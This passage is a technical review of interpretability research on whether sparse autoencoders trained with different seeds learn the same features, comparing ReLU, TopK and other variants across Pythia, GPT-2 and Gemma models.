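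The ReLU SAEs that failed to recover the true dictionary in Plascencia's experiment still reconstructed the data almost perfectly, with an error of at most about 0.1 percent of the activations' squared length. On average, four to eight true features were active, depending on the setting. Full recovery required every true feature to match a different learned feature with a cosine of at least 0.95, but even in the best setting only 3.6 percent of true features had such a match.

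The learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. At width 256, an average activation had between 75 and 123 active features, counting any feature with a strength above 10⁻⁸. That is more than the data's 64 dimensions, so the codes barely restricted the choice of dictionary, and many different dictionaries could reconstruct the data well.

Plascencia also ruled out full-dataset updates, an unusual part of the setup, as the cause of the failures. Another 3,300 runs used ordinary random batches and covered every combination of penalty, width and feature dependence in the experiment's design. Again none recovered the dictionary, though a third of them had only 128 features and couldn't have done so. Greater width helped a little. In one setting, increasing it from 256 to 512 features raised the share of matched true features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

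TopK SAEs did far better on a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, which has 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, about ten of them active at a time. With 16,000 features, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9 percent of the true features at a cosine of 0.95 or more. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. For comparison, these are the typical best cosines in the three experiments that include ReLU SAEs:

| | Dimensions | True features | SAE width | Chance level | ReLU | TopK |
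|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 16 | about 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 256 or 512 | about 0.35 | 0.47–0.73 | Not tested |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 | 1,000 | 16,000 | about 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

ReLU SAEs did poorly in all three studies, but this doesn't show that the L1 penalty was the cause. Song and colleagues' data included negative feature strengths, and their TopK SAEs had the advantage of using the true k. In Plascencia's runs, the penalty failed to produce sparse codes. Tang and colleagues compared encoder rows with the true feature directions, but an encoder row can differ from the direction its feature represents, as happens in feature absorption.

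Poor recovery also doesn't show that the runs disagree with one another. Plascencia reports how well the runs match the true features but not how well they match each other. If their errors are unrelated, two learned features that each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same true feature have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other, which is hardly above chance. But if the runs make the same errors, they could agree almost perfectly.

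### From possible causes to actual ones

Surplus width, a shortage of features, and true features that share a plane are each enough to make runs disagree. The clearest evidence for the effect of a shortage comes from the standard TopK SAE of Nelson and colleagues, because the compressive runs of Song and colleagues were so close to chance. A weak encoder is enough to make codes disagree even when the dictionaries are similar. The evidence that a wrong sparsity level makes runs disagree is less direct. A wrong level can produce wrong features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that the result can depend on the course of training, but they changed the sparsity schedule, not the seed.

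These experiments don't show how often each cause operates in a language model, because the researchers built the causes into their data. They chose how many true features there were, how many were active and which ones shared a plane, all of which are unknown for a real model. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their toy model doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real SAE arises in the same way. Real activations also may not be exact sparse sums, as synthetic ones are by construction.

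Researchers can't identify the cause from the amount of disagreement either. An agreement of about 0.6 came from too few features in one experiment and from signed strengths in another, and in 8 dimensions it can arise by chance. How agreement changes with the settings is more informative. A wider SAE should agree better across seeds if the main problem is too few features, and less if it is too many. Researchers can test this on a real model without knowing its true features, although the two effects could cancel out if common concepts have too many features and rare ones too few.

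## How much feature dictionaries disagree on real models

The first comparisons on a language model suggested that the seed had little effect on which features an SAE learns. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They measured each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature from a run with a different seed, and concluded that the two runs had learned similar features. Paulo and Belrose cite this paper and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) as finding that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds share more than 90 percent of their features.

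Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs only to preserve the model's final predictions when their output replaced the activation, rather than to reconstruct the activation itself. Different seeds then produced quite different features. When the SAEs also had to preserve the activations in later layers, the runs became similar again. Braun and colleagues take this to mean that many different sets of features can lead to the same predictions.

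### Nine runs on Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Two runs shared 42 percent of their features. The overlap was 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, but those dictionaries were much wider, with 131,000 features.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look. EleutherAI's first account of the Pythia experiment reported 53 percent, although the layer, width, amount of data and definition of a shared feature were the same. It isn't clear why the figure changed.

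Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. On average, about 35 percent of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same independent 42 percent chance of a match in each run, only about 1 percent would remain unmatched after eight comparisons, since 0.58⁸ is 0.013. So features must differ greatly in how often they reappear. As the number of runs grew, the unmatched share fell but seemed to level off above zero. Some features might therefore remain unmatched however many runs are compared, though nine are too few to be sure.

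### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs in 96 runs on a billion activations from layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, with 16,384 features and k = 64. The average probability that a feature reappeared in another run was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

The 0.75 average and the 42 percent figure are hard to compare directly because only the second requires features to match by encoder as well as by decoder, and the models and widths also differ. A closer comparison comes from the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on layer 7 of Pythia-160M with 32,768 features, of which 57 percent were stable. Since each stable feature reappears at least 95 percent of the time, the average reappearance probability there must be at least 0.54, which is still higher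 than 0.42. The remaining gap could come from the encoder requirement, the use of MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, or the different training data.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
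|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
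| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable features, but they reconstruct activations less accurately than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. BatchTopK results are almost identical to TopK results, so sharing the budget across a batch seems to make little difference. JumpReLU has fewer unstable features than TopK when both explain 90.2 percent of the variance. Small gaps between rows may not mean much, because a separate comparison of layers gives different figures (8.0 percent unstable and 44.7 percent stable) for what appears to be the same TopK setting on layer 7.

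### Training length, sparsity, width and layer

Longer training makes dictionaries agree more, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but the gains shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off near 8 percent. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

In both studies, however, TopK runs agreed less as k, the number of active features allowed, increased. In the table, raising k from 32 to 80 increases explained variance by 4 percentage points but more than doubles the share of unstable features.

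The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. Even under a looser rule, which ignores the cosine cut-off and only requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree, EleutherAI found that more than 30 percent of features differed at a width of 131,000. But in the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the direction of the effect depended on the layer. Each cell below gives the unstable share followed by the stable share:

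| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% / 42.1% | 10.9% / 55.8% | 4.9% / 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

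In layer 4 of both small models, wider dictionaries agree more, which would make sense if the narrow ones had too few features. In layer 10 of GPT-2 and layer 18 of Gemma 2, wider dictionaries agree less, which would make sense if they had too many. Both explanations are plausible, but width could also affect training in other ways. The jump to 46.8 percent unstable in layer 7 of Pythia fits neither pattern. It is so abrupt that a training problem may have caused it, but the cause is unknown.

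Early layers tend to be the least stable. At the smallest width, the unstable share falls from 21.9 percent in layer 4 to 3.1 percent in layer 10 of GPT-2, and from 4.2 percent in layer 7 to 0.5 percent in layer 18 of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement in early layers, but in their results agreement was nearly constant across the middle layers and dropped in the last one. Agreement also depends on where in a layer the activations come from, but the effect varies by model. MLP outputs gave more agreement than the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

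The lowest agreement by far is in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares TopK SAEs on Gemma 3 and Llama models, including versions with some of their weights removed. Only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matched across seeds, where a match means that each feature is the other's nearest neighbor and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The paper describes this as normal for large TopK dictionaries, because many different sparse decompositions can fit the same activations. But its dictionaries were only eight times as wide as the activations. The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 were about seven times as wide, and at least 56 percent of their features were stable in every layer tested. Something other than dictionary width must explain the difference, possibly training length.

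### Common and rare features

Song and colleagues report some of the highest agreement. They trained seven types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, 500 million tokens and three seeds. TopK did best, with a PW-MCC of about 0.8. When they grouped matched TopK features by how often they fire, the more common features agreed better:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average cosine with partner |
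|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A dictionary has fewer examples from which to learn rare features. A feature that activates 2.4 times per million tokens fires only about 1,200 times in the training run. But frequency is far from a perfect predictor of similarity, which also varies widely within each frequency group. In the rarest group the standard deviation is 0.28, so some very rare features have close matches.

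Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2, where the average unstable feature fires on 0.18 percent of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44 percent. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, the most frequent features had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many features without a close match fired more often than the average fully shared feature. EleutherAI suspects that feature splitting or absorption may explain this. For example, a feature for words starting with S might leave out "short" in one run and "small" in another, giving a common feature a somewhat different direction in each run.

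Song and colleagues tested whether features with similar directions also have similar interpretations. They had GPT-4.1 describe features from the texts that activated them most strongly, then rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with a cosine below about 0.11 and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the trend is clear.

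However, cosine similarity doesn't always match similarity in meaning. In one pair with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58, both features responded to the word "yellow", and their descriptions received a 9. With a cut-off of 0.7, they would count as different features. Some features counted as missing from another run may therefore have a counterpart there with much the same meaning.

### Orphan features

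In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose call features without a shared partner "orphans". To test whether orphans are just noise that researchers can ignore, they had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples. The model then used the explanation to try to tell 100 texts that activate the feature from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

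Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its closest available partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters or short strings inside longer words. Another orphan responded to "the" and other common words in legal and formal texts, and scored 0.91. These are extreme cases, because Paulo and Belrose picked examples where the orphan scored high and its partner scored low.

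A single training run therefore misses some features that a person could understand. But a good explanation of a feature doesn't prove that the language model uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that explanations can score well even for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Are ReLU or TopK SAEs more stable?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that published results conflict on whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable, and the results of Gerasimov and colleagues agree with theirs. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more stable.

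| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable type | ReLU | ReLU | TopK |
| Language model | GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B |
| Measure | Shared features | Stable and unstable features | PW-MCC |
| Basis of comparison | Similar sparsity | Similar sparsity | Highest PW-MCC for each type |

Feature dictionaries trained on real models show large disagreement. Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia, and 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for ReLU on Gemma 2.

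The ReLU SAEs in the two studies seem to behave differently, since the choice of measure probably can't account for the difference between the two studies' results. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81 percent of the features of the sparser ReLU SAE were stable. By definition, these features alone would contribute at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.54, to an average over best matches. The PW-MCC of that SAE should therefore be above the 0.47 that Song and colleagues found on Pythia, unless one-to-one matching lowers it considerably, and one-to-one matching makes almost no difference for TopK SAEs.

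Width is also an unlikely explanation, since the GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs in these two studies both had 16,384 features for 768 dimensions. Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier studies found high agreement partly because their dictionaries were smaller, but Braun and colleagues' dictionaries started with 46,080 features, and about 26,000 were still active after training.

Dead features are a more promising explanation. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose suggested in a discussion of their paper that different numbers of dead features might explain part of the conflict. A dead feature has learned little or nothing, so its direction should match another run's features only by chance, but PW-MCC counts it like any other feature. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had more dead and rarely active features than their TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary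 loss to revive dead features. Their ReLU SAEs must have had very few dead features, since only 0.3 to 0.6 percent of features were unstable.

Still, dead features could explain the whole gap only if they made up about half of the dictionary. That is the share needed to bring the average down to 0.47 if the live ReLU features on Pythia agree as well as the TopK features, at 0.82, and the dead ones match at the chance level of 0.16. Leaving dead features out of the comparison would test this explanation directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* offers a simple filter, which counts a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

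Results on images suggest that dead features aren't the only reason TopK dictionaries can be more consistent across seeds than ReLU ones. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares the two on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. With about 30 active features, the mean correlation coefficient between seeds was 0.88 for TopK and 0.75 for ReLU, even though 99 percent of the ReLU features were usable, so almost none were dead. With about 125 active features, both scored 0.84, so TopK's lead can depend on sparsity.

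On GPT-2, the ReLU SAE with 91 active features explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with k = 32 (85.6 and 86.2 percent) but had far fewer unstable features (0.6 and 5.3 percent). This suggests that differences in reconstruction quality don't fully explain why ReLU SAEs agree more, although capturing less of the activations might help them by leaving out the parts that are hard to learn consistently. The comparison doesn't control for sparsity, since the ReLU SAE used almost three times as many active features.

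Song and colleagues' choice of settings also complicates the comparison. They tried six sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. This gives each type its best result within that range, but it doesn't match the types on sparsity or reconstruction. On Pythia, the best TopK setting was k = 20, the sparsest they tried, and the other two studies found that TopK runs agree more when k is small. The best ReLU setting had the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. On Gemma 2, however, both best settings were inside the range, and TopK still led.

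The language model might matter. Both studies that favor ReLU made the comparison on GPT-2, and the early reports of stable ReLU SAEs also came from GPT-2. Rankings can change between models. In Song and colleagues' experiments, JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia, about the same as ReLU, but 0.74 on Gemma 2, close to TopK.

No single difference between the studies explains the low agreement of the ReLU SAEs on Pythia and Gemma 2. The cause could be the language model, the training recipe, dead features or some combination. An experiment could separate these causes by training both types of SAE on GPT-2 and Pythia with the same recipe and similar sparsity, and reporting agreement with and without dead features. For now, a result about which type is more stable may hold only for the model and recipe tested.

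### Runs that start from the same weights

All these comparisons rely on runs with different initial weights. If two runs start from the same weights, every feature begins as an exact copy of its counterpart, and the runs may agree at the end because neither has moved far from its starting weights. Gemma Scope reportedly uses one seed for all its SAEs, so agreement between them is hard to interpret.

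Brzozowski and Chung show how strong this effect can be in archetypal SAEs, a design that other researchers had proposed as a remedy for seed dependence. Each decoder direction is a weighted average of fixed reference points, found by clustering the activations. The clustering gave the same points every time, so all runs began with identical decoders. The earlier experiments changed the order of the training data and the encoder's initial weights, but never the decoder's starting point. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Song and colleagues, instead kept the data order fixed and changed the initial weights.

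Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Archetypal runs with a shared start remained almost identical throughout training. With different random starts, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest counterpart was only about 0.65 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs that also had random starts. The apparent advantage of the archetypal design therefore came from the shared start. Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking agreement from the beginning of training, because agreement is evidence that the data bring runs together only if the runs started apart.

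When activations lie far from the origin, all directions can share a large component, which raises the agreement expected by chance. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between different cluster centers was 0.36, and subtracting the average activation reduced it to almost zero. Methods that keep features close to the data can therefore seem more consistent than they are, unless researchers center the activations first.

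### Dictionaries of different widths

Even perfect agreement between seeds would hold for only one width. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2. In a method called stitching, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether reconstruction improved.

Features from the larger SAE usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it if their highest cosine similarity with any of its features was below 0.7. These features therefore carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Adding features above 0.7 usually made reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice, but they could replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. By adding the new features and swapping the similar ones, Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288, and reconstruction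 improved on average at each step.

Larger dictionaries can combine existing features as well as add missing ones. Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two per object. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and activate only one per object. The second solution is sparser, so training may produce it even if colour and shape are the more basic features.

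To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of these parts resembled features that smaller SAEs had learned directly. Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one definitive set of features, and they advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

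## Whether unstable features carry information and change conclusions

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the features that fail to reappear between runs do anything, by removing stable and unstable features from their GPT-2 dictionaries and measuring the damage. If the unstable features did nothing, researchers could ignore them and interpret the rest, and disagreement between runs would matter little.

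### Masking stable and unstable features

To mask a feature, they set its strength to zero before the decoder rebuilds the activation and leave the rest of the code unchanged. Stable features fire more than twice as often as unstable ones, so they masked four unstable features for every stable one to avoid removing more activity from the stable group. At that ratio, the unstable group fires about 1.6 times as often as the stable one (4 × 0.18 = 0.72 percent of tokens, against 0.44). They drew ten random sets of features for each group size. They also repeated the measurements after rescaling each masked reconstruction to its original length, to check that the damage didn't come only from shorter vectors.

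The two measures of damage were explained variance and the language model's next-token loss (higher is worse) when the masked reconstruction replaced the real activation. Masking even large numbers of unstable features hardly changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Masking far fewer stable features did much more damage on both measures.

The group sizes make the contrast sharper. About 1,600 of the 16,384 features are unstable, so a test that masks all of them masks only 400 stable features, less than 5 percent of the stable group. Average firing rates imply that about 3 of the 64 features active on a typical token are unstable and about 38 are stable. The other 23 or so are neither. Features in this middle group make up 38 percent of the dictionary, and the masking test leaves them out.

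The four-to-one ratio corrects for how often features fire but not for how strongly. More of the stable features reach high strengths, so a minority of very strong ones could account for much of the damage. Averages can also hide large effects on rare tokens. Removing a feature that fires on 0.18 percent of tokens would raise the average loss by only 0.0018, even if it raised the loss by 1 on each of those tokens. The test therefore gives good reason to ignore unstable features when studying how well an SAE works on average, but less reason when studying a rare behavior.

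There is also some evidence that unstable directions are useful. Gerasimov and colleagues initialized an SAE with features that had all reappeared fairly often and then trained it briefly. Some features moved to directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions helped reconstruction.

### Spelling and phrases

Many unstable features respond to how words are spelled. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, write an explanation of each feature from texts that activate it. Typical unstable features responded to "Tor" at the start of a word or to words containing "wr". Typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to the phrase "no longer". The table shows how often certain words appeared in the explanations, counting only explanations that predicted the feature's activity reasonably well:

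| Word in the explanation | Reappears in under 5% of runs | 5–10% | 90–95% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |

Explanations of stable and unstable features differ enough that GPT-5, given 100 labeled examples, could tell them apart with 88 percent accuracy from the explanations alone. The labels were 0 and 1, and the prompt didn't mention stability. Most of the change in explanations occurs among the least stable features. Those that reappear in 5 to 10 percent of runs are five times as likely to have "phrase" in their explanation as those that reappear in less than 5 percent.

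Some unstable features respond to fragments with no obvious connection, such as words starting with "Rum" or "mist". Text contains far more word fragments than a dictionary can represent separately, so an SAE may have to put several in one feature, and each seed may group them differently. Nobody has directly tested this explanation for the instability. If it is right, the unstable features still carry real information about the text but divide it up arbitrarily.

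### Different directions in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the geometry of the dictionaries. Individual unstable features rarely reappear from one run to the next, but as a group, they occupy much the same part of the space in every run.

They first estimated how many dimensions each group uses. The singular values of a set of directions measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives shares p, and the effective rank is

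exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75, because the second set lies mostly along one axis. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 498 for unstable features and 621 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions. For features that reappear in at most 1 percent of runs, it was about 451.

They then took the main axes of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable features lay in the subspace those axes span. The subspace from one run approximated the others well. This alone is weak evidence, because a random 384-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture about half the squared length of arbitrary directions, and all the dictionaries concentrate where the activations vary most.

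A second test, by Gerasimov and colleagues, is more convincing. They trained a linear classifier to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on a run with a different seed as on the run it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of features it labels unstable that really are, was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on how strictly they defined "unstable". Labeling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. So the individual unstable directions change with the seed, but the region they lie in is fairly predictable.

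Features learned from different seeds can share a subspace even when almost none of them match, as the earlier rotation example and the low-rank toy model showed. Gerasimov and colleagues present this as evidence for one mechanism of instability, not as a full explanation. They also note that which features count as stable or unstable depends on the cut-offs for cosine similarity and reappearance, although the main trends hold for other reasonable cut-offs.

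### Curved concepts

A shared subspace may have no preferred directions because the model doesn't store the concept as a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that language models place many concepts on curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, days of the week form a loop, and colors form a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When they moved activations from one value's average position to another's, the model's outputs changed smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes.

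An SAE can represent a curve with a few features that together span the subspace containing it and are all active at every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. An SAE can also use many features that each cover a short stretch of the curve, which they call tiling. In synthetic data built from known shapes, capture worked best when the SAE had about four active features. With more active features, many redundant ones fired at each point and individual features became less specific. SAEs trained on language models tend to mix capture and tiling.

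Each solution can take more than one form. If the curve lies in a plane, any two independent directions span that plane (though the signs of the strengths can limit the choice), and a tiling can start anywhere along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that different seeds may return different but equally valid dictionaries. They offer this as an explanation of other researchers' results and don't test it by comparing seeds.

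Suppose hue runs around a circle and each run covers it with six features, 60 degrees apart. One run might center its features on red, yellow, green and so on, and another on the colors halfway between. Each feature has a partner 30 degrees away, at a cosine of 0.87, so all six count as matches. Yet a researcher would label the first run's feature "red" and its partner "orange". Two features can therefore pass a cosine cut-off and still differ in meaning. In subspaces with more dimensions, the features from two runs may not match at all.

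The same geometry could make steering unreliable. Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the activation to change what the model does. If the concept lies on a circle, adding a single direction moves the activation off the circle instead of around it, to a region where the model's activations may rarely fall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest comparing groups of features instead of single ones. On their synthetic data, they recovered the original shapes by finding features that often fire together or systematically do not.

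### Random networks with plausible features

The untrained GPT-2 mentioned earlier shows that a feature can have a convincing explanation even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. Given texts with certain tokens marked, it then used the explanation to judge whether those were the tokens that activate the feature.

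The scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word never produced the same input twice. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect features with no consistent meaning.

A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn an easily explained feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. Features became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random ones.

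Gerasimov and colleagues also compared seeds on the untrained GPT-2. The share of stable features in its SAEs dropped sharply and most features were unstable, whereas the trained model kept a large stable group across a wide range of cosine cut-offs. Here, checking whether features reappeared across seeds distinguished learned structure from random weights, which the explanations alone would not have done. The shortage of features suggested above might also contribute to the instability, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and the dictionary has only 16,384 features.

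*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random instead. Its baselines fix either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values and train the rest. They scored almost as well as normal SAEs on three common tests:

| Test | Baselines with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
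| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behavior through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If two SAEs had different fixed random directions, their dictionaries would match only by chance, yet both could score well. The same benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that two runs learned the same features. Stability is also insufficient evidence of learning, since two SAEs with the same fixed random directions would agree perfectly without having learned any of them.

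### Similar dictionaries with different codes

Even when two SAEs have similar dictionaries, they may activate different features. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, changing the seeds for both initialization and training. The dictionaries had a PW-MCC of 0.81, but the overlap between the two runs' active features, measured as in the synthetic experiments, was only 0.40. This means that only about 23 of the 40 active features in each run had their partner active in the other.

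The two codes disagree mostly on weak features. If all active features were equally strong, this much mismatch would make the distance between the codes at least 93 percent of their length, but the measured distance was 49 percent. A researcher who looks only at the strongest features on a sentence would therefore see more agreement than one who lists every active feature.

Replacing the encoder with a separate sparse-coding algorithm had removed most of the disagreement in codes on synthetic data, but it didn't help on Pythia, where the overlap for standard TopK SAEs fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35. So the encoder isn't the main problem here. Either the remaining differences between the dictionaries matter a great deal, or the dictionaries allow several good codes for the same activation.

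Dictionary similarity is also a poor measure of the problem's size. On the vision model DINOv2, standard TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.84, nearly the same as on Pythia, but the overlap between their active features was 0.52.

### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Researchers often stop training when the reconstruction error levels off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shows how misleading that can be. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, one measure is how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. On a scale where 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros, the SAEs trained on 5 million activations were on average only 0.007 below the reference. Yet they shared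 just 2.2 percent of their features with it:

| Model and SAE type | Shared at 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

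Agreement looks much higher without the cosine cut-off. In the BatchTopK run on 5 million activations from Gemma, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner for 67 percent of features, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Such partners can have little in common. In one pair from a ReLU SAE, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

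These runs probably all started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs given as examples, the features have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With independent starting weights and at least 16,384 positions, even one such match would be very unlikely. The pair at position 2782 is especially strong evidence because its average cosine is below 0.2, so the two features have little in common except their position.

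Runs that start from the same initialization tend to agree more, as happened with the archetypal SAEs. The percentages in the table may therefore be higher than they would be for runs with different seeds. The ReLU figures could be particularly inflated, because a feature that never moves from its starting direction matches its counterpart in the other run perfectly.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed but also says that each activation was used only once. With the same batch size throughout, these can't both be true, because 5 million activations fill only a hundredth as many batches as 500 million. Some of the rise in agreement may therefore come from longer training.

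Two studies presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning compare different seeds and reach similar conclusions. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, short training runs on stored activations appeared to have converged when judged by reconstruction error, but the similarity of their decoders was still within 1.5 percent of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training made the decoders more alike, but agreement in which features fired and what they did took longer to improve. This fits the results of Nelson and colleagues, whose dictionaries agreed much better than their codes did.

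Liu found the same delay in the small arithmetic model described earlier and in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In one layer of the largest, dictionaries of very different widths all reached agreement 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training. Early agreement can be misleading, however. When Liu resampled dead features, the similarity between seeds jumped to 0.89 by epoch 10, then fell below that of runs without resampling. The jump probably occurred because resampling targets badly reconstructed inputs, which are much the same in every run.

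### Conclusions tested with another dictionary

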